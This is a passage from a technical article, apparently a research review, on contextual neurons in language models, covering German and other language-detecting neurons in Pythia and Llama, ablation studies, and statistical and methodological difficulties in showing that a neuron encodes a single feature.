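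The six heads also supply only part of a first-layer neuron's input. The heads that attend to the last few tokens help detect short phrases, and their denominators vary too much for the same approximation. A neuron could respond to British text through the six stable heads and to an unrelated phrase through the others. Its word scores would still look clean, so clean scores aren't enough to show that a neuron is monosemantic.

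Gibson leaves deeper layers to future work. In those layers, a token's vector already contains the results of earlier attention and MLPs, so it no longer splits into a word part and a position part. Gibson also suggests grouping texts by their denominators and using different constants for each group, which should help with code and other unusual texts.

Many newer models pose a further problem because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A head in such a model could attend more to one word than another at even positions and the reverse at odd positions, in which case words would have no fixed f(x). Gibson briefly examined Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, and could not rule this out. The French, Go and patent neurons are all in Pythia models and beyond the first layer, so nobody can yet check them with this method.

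## What do contextual neurons do for the model's predictions?

Gibson's two neurons for British text respond to nearly the same words but push the model's output in opposite directions, so knowing what activates a neuron is not enough to tell us what it does. The most detailed study of what a contextual neuron does is *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023). It examines how a single neuron for German text, L3N669 (neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M), affects the later layers and how it changes during training.

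### How much the German neuron matters

Quirke and colleagues first measured how well each neuron detects German. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, all from the European Parliament part of The Pile. They fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 of these and tested it on the other 4,000. L3N669 had the highest F1, at 0.97. Labelling everything German would give an F1 of 0.67, since half the text was German. Because English was the only other language tested, a neuron that responds to any language except English could also score 0.97.

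They then used mean ablation, which fixes the neuron at its average activation on English text. This removes only the difference between German and English, whereas setting the neuron to zero would also remove any constant output that later layers depend on. In the fully trained model, mean ablation raised the loss on German text by over 10%. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar increase of 8% for French in the same model, although they set their neuron to zero.

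### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can have both a direct and an indirect effect on the model's predictions. The direct effect comes from its output, a·w_out, which stays in the residual stream until the end of the model, where it affects the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. The neuron also has an indirect effect if later layers, which read the residual stream, respond to its output. Pythia 70M has six layers, numbered from 0, so only layers 4 and 5 can respond to L3N669.

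To separate the two effects, Quirke and colleagues saved the later layers' outputs from one run of the model and inserted them into another. Let a be the neuron's normal activation and m its English average, and let R(a) and R(m) be what the later layers add to the residual stream in each case. There are four combinations:

| Run | Neuron's own output | Later layers' output |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | a·w_out | R(a) |
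| Full ablation | m·w_out | R(m) |
| Direct effect only | m·w_out | R(a) |
| Indirect effect only | a·w_out | R(m) |

Each effect is the rise in loss compared with the original model. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the effect of full ablation, because the loss is not a linear function of the residual stream. Both the direct and indirect effects were large on German text.

The neuron's direct effect on each token can be computed from the weights. If w_out is the neuron's output weight vector and u_t is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of token t, then w_out·u_t is how much the neuron directly raises that logit per unit of activation, ignoring the final rescaling. Quirke and colleagues averaged this separately for 188 tokens frequent in German but not English and 188 frequent in English but not German. On average, the neuron strongly raises the logits of the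 German tokens and barely changes those of the English ones. The English tokens still become less likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

### Contextual n-grams

The indirect effect works at least partly through n-grams (sequences of n tokens). Quirke and colleagues found neurons in the later layers that recognise the beginning of a common German sequence and make its next token more likely, but only when L3N669 is active. They call these sequences contextual n-grams.

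As an invented example, suppose a later neuron's pre-activation is the sum of three terms: 2 if the last two tokens begin a certain German phrase, 2 if L3N669 is active, and a bias of −3. If both conditions are met, the pre-activation is 1 and the neuron activates. If only one is met, the pre-activation is −1 and the neuron's output stays close to zero. Quirke and colleagues note that in the real model, the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons. Several later neurons probably help complete each sequence.

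For their main tests, they used 189 three-token sequences, or trigrams. To find these, they looked for places in the text where the original model predicted the third token well, where ablating L3N669 made the prediction much worse, and where the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. To check that the model was using the trigram, they placed each one after 20 tokens chosen at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. These prompts have no topic or grammar, so the model can use little except the trigram and the fact that the other tokens are German.

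In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. This is weak evidence about German trigrams in general, because Quirke and colleagues chose these trigrams for their dependence on the neuron. They also chose trigrams with a low initial loss, which makes the same absolute increase a larger percentage. They acknowledge the selection and say they are uncertain whether L3N669 also contributes to other circuits.

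L3N669 responds to one kind of input, German text. Whether it also has one kind of effect depends on how broadly we describe the effect. It makes German continuations more likely, so the descriptions of its input and output agree, as Bricken and colleagues require of a good feature. But which tokens it promotes depends on the preceding words, because different n-grams become available to the later layers. A neuron that promotes different words in different places is therefore not necessarily polysemantic.

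### Neurons that appear and vanish in training

The Pythia suite includes checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points during training. Quirke and colleagues used them to see when L3N669 began to detect German and when the rest of the model began to use that neuron.

Around checkpoint 10, the model quickly became much better at predicting both English and German, and learned almost all of the 189 trigrams. L3N669 became a good detector at about the same time, with an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. But ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. This increase grew gradually to over 10% at checkpoint 100. Ablation had a negligible effect on the trigrams before checkpoint 30.

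Oddly, the model's trigram predictions hardly improved while this dependence grew. It could already complete the trigrams without L3N669, and later needed the neuron to do about as well. Ablation shows how much a trained model depends on a neuron, which can be far more than the model gained from having it. So the 10% figure doesn't mean that a model trained without such a neuron would be 10% worse at German.

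Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, because it connects two parts that had already formed separately. They don't know why it forms, but their best guess is that it reduces interference. There are very many n-grams and each is rare, so the model probably stores them in superposition, and unrelated text may partly activate them. Requiring L3N669 to be active would suppress German n-grams in English text. This explanation seems plausible to me, but they didn't test it, and if it is right, the connection should lower the loss on some text, perhaps text other than the selected trigrams.

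It is also unclear whether the sudden improvement around checkpoint 10 reflects how such features naturally form. The improvement coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, the early phase when training steps gradually get larger, and Quirke and colleagues think the warm-up may partly explain it. A shorter workshop abstract of *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* describes the German neuron as forming gradually, whereas the full paper places most of its formation in the sudden phase. The data partly support both descriptions, since the neuron's F1 rose quickly but its importance didn't.

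Many neurons besides L3N669 detected German. In at least one checkpoint, 229 neurons, about 2% of those in the model, reached an F1 of at least 0.85. Most formed around checkpoint 10 and had lost much of their accuracy by checkpoint 15. Ablating them one at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language.

One possible explanation is redundancy. If 50 neurons carry the same signal, removing any one of them changes little, even if the model uses the signal. Ablating them together would test this, but Quirke and colleagues report only individual ablations for the group. They compare these neurons to some that Ranadive and colleagues found in image classifiers. Those neurons respond to a single class of image early in training and later stop doing so. But their importance rose and fell with their selectivity, while most of the early German neurons never seemed to matter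 much.

The checkpoints all come from one training run, so they leave open whether another seed would produce a neuron like L3N669.

### Language neurons in a larger model

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* covers one neuron in one very small model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with over 100 times as many parameters. The experiment used 54 prompts for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages.

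For each prompt, the method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the five highest logits. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for that prompt, then multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the sum of the five logits changes with that activation. This attribution score includes the neuron's direct and indirect effects. The method keeps neurons whose score is at least 0.5% of the total.

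It then uses AUROC to measure how well each neuron's attribution score separates one language from the rest. For German, AUROC is the probability that the neuron's score is higher on a randomly chosen German prompt than on a randomly chosen prompt in another language. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Values of 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation, with German prompts scoring highest at 1 and lowest at 0.

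Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language, with the largest concentration in the final layers. These are some of the strongest:

| Neuron | Language | AUROC | Average share of attribution in that language | In the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L31/N742− | Hindi | 1.000 | 24.13% | 0.00% |
| L31/N4787− | Arabic | 1.000 | 9.42% | 0.01% |
| L31/N1000− | German | 1.000 | 4.54% | 0.00% |
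| L26/N808− | French | 1.000 | 3.19% | 0.00% |

The minus signs appear because a Llama neuron's activation, unlike a Pythia neuron's, can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. The paper describes each sign separately. A Llama neuron could therefore respond to one context with positive values and to an unrelated one with negative values, which would reverse its effect on the residual stream.

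Attribution scores can also change sign when the activation doesn't. Negative activations of L29/N12010 contribute 2.42% on average to the most likely tokens on English prompts, but −3.00% on Hindi prompts. A neuron with a single function could produce both scores, because the most likely tokens differ between the two languages. For example, a neuron that always favoured words in Latin letters would make the English answers more likely and the Hindi ones less likely.

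Not all of these neurons are contextual. Each language has only six prompts, which share nearly all their wording, so a neuron that responds to one word of the prompt can separate the languages perfectly. L0/N2765−, whose description mentions tokens corresponding to "Answer", has an AUROC of 1.000 for English. L0/N1050+, which responds to "Ant", has the same score for German, where the word for answer is "Antwort". Comparing the same token in different contexts, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would help exclude such neurons.

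The paper reports finding no single neuron that controls the output language. It lists attribution scores for the language neurons but no results from changing their activations. It does include such an intervention on a different task, with 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Multiplying the activation of only one neuron, L23/N8079, by a suitable factor changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The method can therefore find a single influential neuron when there is one, but the negative result for language would be stronger if it came from a similar intervention.

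Groups of neurons can control the output language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), whose models include Llama 3.1 8B, did this by adding to the activations of language-specific neurons, though it cautions that the fluency of the resulting text needs more testing. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, amplifying these neurons steered three models towards nearly all of 18 languages, but generally made them worse at tasks in languages other than the amplified one. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) got a similar result by changing a small set of latents in the final layers. These latents come from a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers, so the result doesn't show how many neurons would have to be changed to get the same effect.

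### What the comparison says about scale

These results may reflect a trend from one important German neuron in a small model to hundreds of less important ones in a large model. This would fit the neuron splitting that Gurnee and colleagues proposed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also suggests that the Llama neurons may handle subcategories of language processing, such as producing a certain part of speech in one language.

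But the two studies measured different things. Quirke and colleagues measured how much worse the model predicts German text without the signal from L3N669. They didn't test whether activating the neuron on English text makes the model switch to German, so L3N669 may not control the output language either. The Llama experiment didn't measure how much ablating Llama's best German neuron raises the loss on ordinary German text. L31/N742− accounts for 24% of the attribution on Hindi prompts, so it might well matter a great deal for Hindi.

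Pythia 70M also had many neurons that could detect German, at least for a while, so this isn't unique to large models. The two models also differ in their training data, the design of their neurons and whether they were further trained as a chat assistant, any of which could affect how they represent languages. A cleaner test would be to fix the best German neuron in each Pythia model at its average activation on English text and compare the rise in loss on the same German text.

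## What would show that a contextual neuron encodes only one feature?

Gurnee and colleagues thought that the French, Go and patent neurons appeared monosemantic, but said that current methods do not allow conclusive statements about monosemanticity.

To prove that a neuron encodes only "this text is French", someone would have to decide exactly what counts as French, then check the neuron against billions of tokens. Deciding what counts is hard because some text, such as an English menu with French dish names, is borderline for us, and the model's category may differ from ours. The French neuron's response to French names in other languages could be an error or part of what it detects. Checking the neuron is hard because it may encode another feature that is too rare to appear in any sample of manageable size. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues knew of no work that had rigorously shown a neuron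 in a transformer language model to be monosemantic, although they thought researchers had done this convincingly for image classifiers.

### High scores can hide a second feature

A balanced test can hide a second feature, because precision depends on how common a context is. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of French tokens and 0.1% of all other tokens. On a test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, its precision is 900/901, or 99.9%, and its F1 is about 0.95.

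In a million tokens from a corpus that is 0.5% French, the same neuron is active on 4,500 French tokens and 995 others. About 18% of its activations are on non-French tokens, and its F1 is 0.86.

These 995 activations may be scattered noise, but they could also come from a single context that the neuron encodes as a second feature. For example, if one in every thousand non-French tokens is Korean, a neuron that is active on all Korean text and no other non-French text would have the same 0.1% rate.

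AUROC, the measure used in the Llama experiment on language neurons, doesn't reveal this problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of token is. If we count only whether the neuron is active, its AUROC is 0.95 on both the balanced test and the corpus.

Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of scientific papers and found a neuron that separated them from randomly chosen other tokens with an F1 above 0.95. But paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

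### Rare contexts are missing from most samples

If a context turns up r times per token on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in N tokens is about

1 − e^(−rN)

A context that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of a million tokens (rN = 0.1). We would need about 30 million tokens for a 95% chance. But 300 billion tokens of training data would contain this context about 30,000 times, which may be enough for the model to learn something about it.

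If we examine n randomly chosen passages and find no unexpected activations, we can be 95% confident that such activations occur in fewer than about 3/n of all passages. The number of passages matters more than the number of tokens, because neighbouring tokens usually share a context. A million tokens is only about 2,000 passages of 512 tokens, so finding no unexpected activations in them would rule out other activating contexts only if they make up more than about 0.15% of passages.

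This also assumes that the corpus contains the second context. Gurnee and colleagues found language neurons using Europarl passages that contain about 14 million tokens. Europarl consists of parliamentary proceedings, so no sample of it, however large, could show whether the French neuron also responds to HTTP requests. Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the activations of their most relevant neurons on larger text datasets, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

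Testing a neuron on a narrow range of text can make it seem to encode only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that activate on a two-word phrase, such as "prime factors", but not on other pairs containing one of the two words. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, and their responses to unrelated phrases became apparent only in a much wider range of text. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M (70M.L1.N111) activates on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

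Even a very large search can mislead if we look only at the strongest activations. Gurnee and colleagues studied the neuron 70M.L1.N111 on 300 million tokens, but its top activations were also available for 10 billion tokens. In the larger set, 16 of the top 20 were on the fragment "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw just this list might conclude that the neuron responds only to one group of German words. This neuron is a phrase neuron, not a contextual one, and there are good reasons to expect more mixing in phrase neurons, but the same sampling problem applies to contextual neurons.

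### Top examples can look meaningful for any direction

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied how far we can trust lists of top examples. They used BERT, an older language model from Google, to turn about 625,000 sentences from four datasets into vectors. They then found the ten sentences in a dataset with the highest value on a given coordinate.

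For coordinate 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list suggests a clear meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated.

To see how common this was, annotators for Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of 25 coordinates and 82% of 33 random directions, but for only 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. Coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

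Their explanation is partly geometric. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and within a region, similar sentences have similar vectors. So the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning. The annotators also varied a lot in how many patterns they found. One found 27 patterns in 30 sets, while another found 30 in 52.

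Shi and colleagues point out that the experiment reports no confidence intervals. With only 25 coordinates, a result of 80% is compatible with a true share of about 60% to 90%. The experiment therefore can't show that coordinates and random directions are equally likely to look meaningful, although both clearly differ from random sentences.

These coordinates also come from the output of BERT's final layer, not from MLP neurons, and there is less reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates there. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how many MLP neurons are mixed. But it shows that a convincing list of top examples is poor evidence of monosemanticity, because random directions produce such lists too. The evidence for the French neuron is stronger because it includes ablations and comparisons across contexts.

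More recent studies of MLP neurons have the same problem. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) re-examined a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic". They took 1,000 texts from the top 1% of its activations and found several distinct concepts, including quantities and indefinite articles. Even this wider sample leaves out the lower 99%, and their descriptions were less accurate for weaker activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) also defines a neuron's behaviour by the texts that activate it strongly, so both methods could miss a second feature that produces only moderate activations.

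A neuron's top examples can also suggest a second feature that the neuron doesn't encode. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a neuron in an image classifier whose top images suggested two concepts, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". When they tested the concepts separately, the activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards. The beards may just have appeared in the same images as the coats.

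### What counts as a second feature

If a neuron doesn't match its label exactly, it isn't necessarily polysemantic. A neuron that someone found by searching for French could differ from the label in several ways:

| What the neuron encodes | Example | Result on a test for French |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated features | French and HTTP requests | High recall, lower precision |
| A broader feature | Any Romance language | High recall, lower precision |
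| A union of related features | French text, and French names in English text | High recall, lower precision |
| A narrower feature | French legal text | High precision, lower recall |
| One feature plus weak background activity | Strong on French, faint on scattered other tokens | Depends on the cut-off for "active" |

Precision and recall can't distinguish a neuron for French and HTTP requests, which is clearly polysemantic, from a neuron for Romance languages, which may encode a single feature. We therefore have to read the texts on which the neuron is unexpectedly active and decide whether they belong together.

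Whether a neuron encodes only one feature depends on how finely we divide the world into features. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active only on the dogs and the cat. They score each description by dividing the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. If our only labels were "dog" and "cat", we would conclude that the neuron mixes two features, but if we also had "pet", we would conclude that it encodes one.

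The paper-title neuron is similar, in that it is badly mixed if the feature is "title of a paper", but "title or heading" describes nearly everything that Gurnee and colleagues saw it respond to. The labels of their athlete neurons also needed changing. They calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to anything related to the sport. The one for ice hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada. So the best description of a neuron can be broader than its original label, or can overlap with it only partly.

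But descriptions can't be broadened without limit, or every neuron would count as monosemantic. Oikarinen and colleagues treat "water OR river" as a single concept, which is reasonable when scoring descriptions. By the same rule, "Korean OR academic citations OR HTTP requests OR English dialogue" would also be a single concept.

One way to choose between descriptions of a neuron is to test which one correctly predicts its response to new kinds of text. Suppose a neuron is active on French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, the four Romance languages in the Europarl data. If its feature is "Romance language", it should also be active on Romanian. If it has learned four separate languages, there is no particular reason to expect this. The test is imperfect because Romanian shares many word fragments with Italian and might activate an Italian detector. It is still useful because the broad description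 could fail it, whereas a list of the four known languages makes no prediction about Romanian.

Some researchers have concluded that there is no single correct level of detail. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes that judgements of monosemanticity depend on the input data, the evaluation method and how finely one divides meanings. It compares populations of neurons by how concentrated their outputs are on a few vocabulary tokens, rather than giving a fixed formal definition. This is sensible for studying trends, but it doesn't show whether a particular French neuron has a second meaning.

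### How newer work evaluates descriptions of neurons

Researchers often use a score to decide whether a description fits a neuron, so Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They started with the correct labels for a neuron. In one test, they removed half of the positive labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they added random false positive labels until there were twice as many positive labels, to imitate a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

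Of 18 scoring methods, only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the overlap score from the pet example. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels, AUROC fell for only 59% of neurons. The common practice of checking whether the top examples fit the description did worst. Its score never fell, because a broader description fits the top examples at least as well as the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure recall, because they use the description to predict the neuron's activity. In sparse probing, where the neuron's activity is used to predict the label, the same quantity is precision.

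The scores failed mainly because many neurons are rarely active. Nearly all the scores detected the false labels when a neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, but several stopped detecting them as activity became rarer. Correlation also failed when the sample was half top examples and half random ones. These results are a good reason to prefer F1 to AUROC for contexts like French. However, the paper-title neuron had a high F1, so a good score can't compensate for a test set in which the important counterexamples are rare.

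Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that no single score is enough and use four:

- **Clarity:** whether new texts written from the description activate the neuron more than ordinary texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** whether existing texts that fit the description activate the neuron more than those that don't.
- **Purity:** whether the strong activations are limited to texts that fit the description.
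- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the neuron's activation makes the model write more about the described concept.

A language model writes the new texts and judges which texts fit. The existing texts come from The Pile and include some that activate the neuron less strongly, as well as those that activate it most.

Puri and colleagues applied these scores to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The averages were 0.67 for clarity, 0.74 for responsiveness, 0.61 for purity and 0.01 for faithfulness. In layer 12, purity was only 0.43, and after inspecting 50 features by hand, they judged many of the neurons there to be highly polysemantic. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked at the neurons whose descriptions scored in the top 10% on a popular measure of how accurately a language model can predict a neuron's activations from its description. These neurons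 had worse purity than the average neuron, so a description can score well while missing some of what activates the neuron.

Of the four measures, purity comes closest to measuring whether a contextual neuron encodes only one feature, but it depends on the neuron's description as well as the neuron. A neuron that responds to both Korean and citations would have low purity if described as "Korean" and high purity if described as "Korean or citations". Puri and colleagues accept this because they aim to find accurate descriptions, not to prove monosemanticity. To use purity as a test for a single feature, we would first need a description that names only one feature.

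The faithfulness result is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by various factors while the model continued random texts. If a neuron's activation was close to zero on those texts, multiplying it would have changed very little. They instead set sparse autoencoder latents to multiples of their highest observed activation, so the latents' higher score (about 0.17) isn't directly comparable.

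Other work tries to measure monosemanticity without a description. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither labelled concepts nor a separate model to judge similarity, but it applies the score to latents, not MLP neurons. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) comes closer to contextual neurons by examining a score based on how sparse a neuron's activations are, using Pythia models and Gurnee and colleagues' labels for programming languages and text sources. But a neuron with sparse activations can still encode more than one feature. For example, a neuron that responds only to Korean and HTTP requests would be inactive on nearly all text. The paper also uses sparse probing to decide which neurons are monosemantic, so it can't independently confirm that they are.

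### A stricter test

A stricter test of the French neuron would begin with a written description of the feature, including how we expect the neuron to respond to borderline cases such as French names in English text. If we write the description after seeing the results, we can too easily broaden it to fit them.

We would then sample from every activation level by dividing the range of activations into intervals, reading the same number of examples from each, and weighting the results by how many tokens each interval contains. Most tokens in a random sample don't activate the neuron, and a list of top examples contains only extreme cases. Suppose a neuron has 5,000 weak activations, 40% of them outside French text, and 500 strong ones, 2% of them outside French text. The top examples would make the neuron look 98% French, but 2,010 of its 5,500 activations, or 37%, are outside French text.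 If the strong activations are ten times as large as the weak ones, the share of total activation outside French text is 21%. Both figures are worth reporting, because faint background activity may be common and still have little effect.

We should look for a second feature mainly in text where we expect no French. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at the strongest activations within such text, since random samples and averages are likely to miss rare features. We could collect equal amounts of Korean, code, legal documents, chemical formulas and so on, regardless of how common they are in the training data. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen Korean passages activated the neuron, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such passages do. That would give others a claim they can check in place of "appears monosemantic", though it would cover only the contexts we thought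 of and would not prove that the neuron is monosemantic.

If unexpected text activates the neuron, comparing the same token in different contexts can help explain why. The words "pain" and "chat" exist in both French and English, so a French neuron should be more active on them in French text. An HTTP request might activate the neuron because it contains the language code "fr". If only that code and the few tokens after it activate the neuron, it is probably responding to evidence of French. If ordinary parts of HTTP requests activate it even when the requests contain nothing related to French, the neuron also responds to a second context.

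The last step is to test whether the model uses these unexpected activations. On the tokens where they occur, we could fix the neuron at its average value for non-French text and measure how the loss changes on those tokens and later ones. A rise in loss would suggest that the activation was useful in the second context, especially if similar changes to randomly chosen neurons had less effect. A fall would suggest that the activation was interfering with the model's predictions. No change could mean that the model doesn't use the activation or that the activation is redundant, so we should also ablate the neuron together with others that are active on the same tokens.

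## Can a neuron's meanings be separated by the texts that activate it or by how strongly it responds?

If a neuron responds to several kinds of text, there are two fairly simple ways to try to tell which kind caused each activation. Both look only at the neuron's activations and ignore the weights that produce them. One groups the activating texts by meaning. The other assumes that each kind of text activates the neuron at its own typical strength. For the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, the first approach should sort the texts into four groups, and the second should find four separate ranges of activation.

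### Giving one neuron several descriptions

Kopf and colleagues developed PRISM because most automatic methods give each neuron a single description, even if the neuron is mixed. PRISM first runs a model on 512-token excerpts from web pages and averages the neuron's activation over each excerpt. Averaging suits contextual neurons, which tend to stay active throughout a passage. PRISM then takes 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest averages.

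A second model turns each excerpt into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm divides the embeddings into five clusters. It starts with five centres, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its embeddings. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short description.

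K-means returns five clusters even for a neuron with one feature, so the number of clusters doesn't show how many features a neuron has. PRISM instead measures how mixed a neuron is by embedding the five descriptions and averaging the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A low average suggests a mixed neuron. Seven people also described the clusters for eight neurons and latents, then rated how similar their own descriptions were. Their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's scores. For one mixed neuron in GPT-2 XL, for example, their rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. But the participants worked from PRISM's clusters, so the study didn't test whether those clusters were the right way to divide the texts.

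To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts to fit each one. They then used AUROC to measure how well the neuron's activation separated these from 1,000 random texts. They did this for 60 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, 20 from each of three layers:

| Descriptions tested | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| PRISM with only one cluster | 0.75 |
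| GPT-Explain, an earlier method with one description | 0.64 |
| Five descriptions taken from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |
| Five descriptions taken from other neurons, average | 0.52 |

The comparison of 0.85 with 0.64 overstates PRISM's advantage, because PRISM's score is the highest of five descriptions. Even descriptions of the wrong neurons reach 0.65 when only the best of five counts. PRISM with one cluster also scores higher than GPT-Explain, so some of the improvement may come from how PRISM samples and describes texts rather than from dividing them into clusters. This is tentative, since the confidence intervals overlap. With ten clusters, the best score rose to 0.88 but the average fell to 0.61. Kopf and colleagues attribute the fall to coherent patterns being split up, which we would expect if many neurons have fewer than ten distinct meanings.

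The results were worse for 60 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the AUROC was 0.71 for the best description and 0.52 for the average. The five descriptions of a Llama neuron were often hardly more similar to each other than descriptions picked at random. Llama's neurons may be extremely mixed, but an average AUROC close to chance suggests that many of the descriptions were wrong. A low similarity score is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

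Even accurate descriptions may not correspond to separate features. For example, the "possibly monosemantic" GPT-2 XL neuron has three descriptions (quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles), each with an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99. But someone describing a personal experience will probably write "a" many times and mention how long things took, so a text written for one description may fit all three. Testing texts that fit only one description, such as personal stories with no indefinite articles, would be more informative.

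### Breaking explanations into parts

*NeuronScope* groups explanations instead of texts. GPT-4o first reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and drafts broad explanations, keeping every pattern that seems plausible. It then splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". The method embeds these conditions and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance. *NeuronScope* measures how mixed the neuron is by the number of groups found.

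The method then takes the condition nearest the centre of each group and tries to improve its wording over up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o proposes eight new versions, and a separate model predicts the neuron's activations from each one. A version's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations on texts not used for the drafts. The highest-scoring version goes on to the next round.

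The experiments covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. This selection is unlikely to include neurons for rare contexts such as Go code. Llama's neurons had between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings on average, depending on the layer, while those in the other two models had between 2.2 and 2.5. Rewording raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

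This improvement shows that feedback from activations helps with wording. It doesn't show whether several descriptions predict a neuron's activations better than one good description would, because the only baseline with a score was the same method without the rewording step, which used the same groups. The paper also compares its descriptions with those from an earlier method that gives one description per neuron, but it doesn't report scores for that comparison.

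The paper's own examples suggest that it sometimes divides a single feature. Neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama has three groups of explanations:

- common words with altered spelling, such as added accents or odd capital letters
- irregular strings of letters with no recognisable word behind them
- unusual runs of vowels or consonants, especially at the beginning or end of a word

*NeuronScope* presents these as several meanings that coexist in one neuron. But a neuron that responds to unusual letter sequences would respond to all three, so I would call it faceted, in the sense Gurnee and colleagues use for knives, forks and spoons, rather than polysemantic.

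Neuron 12085 in the same layer is a clearer case. Its three descriptions are the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. Rolla is a town in Missouri, so everything that fits the first description also fits the third. The method counts three meanings, though the single description "names of towns" might be enough.

The method can also lose a neuron's most distinctive meaning, even when it produces too many groups. One of the three draft descriptions of neuron 8893 was that it activates on words related to calculation, such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The other two were about comments and incomplete code. The six final descriptions cover symbols, comments and faulty or unfinished code, but not calculation.

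### Different concepts, different strengths

The second approach comes from Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They studied BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, using labelled datasets of film reviews, emotions, news topics and encyclopedia articles. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. For each label, they ranked the coordinates by their average absolute value and called the top 30% salient.

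Coordinates that were salient for one concept were usually salient for others. In GPT-2, the salient coordinates for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. This overlap shows that concepts share the coordinates with the largest values, but it is weak evidence that those coordinates encode unrelated features. A coordinate that has a large value on all text would be salient for every concept without distinguishing any of them. Positive and negative reviews also have a lot in common.

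Haider and colleagues then looked at how a coordinate's values are distributed for each concept. They found that these distributions are roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped), often with different averages. In Llama, over 90% of the coordinates came close enough to a Gaussian on every dataset to pass their test. The abstract says that the distributions for different concepts have "minimal overlap", but the detailed results are much more mixed. For each coordinate and each pair of concepts, they measured how much the two distributions overlap:

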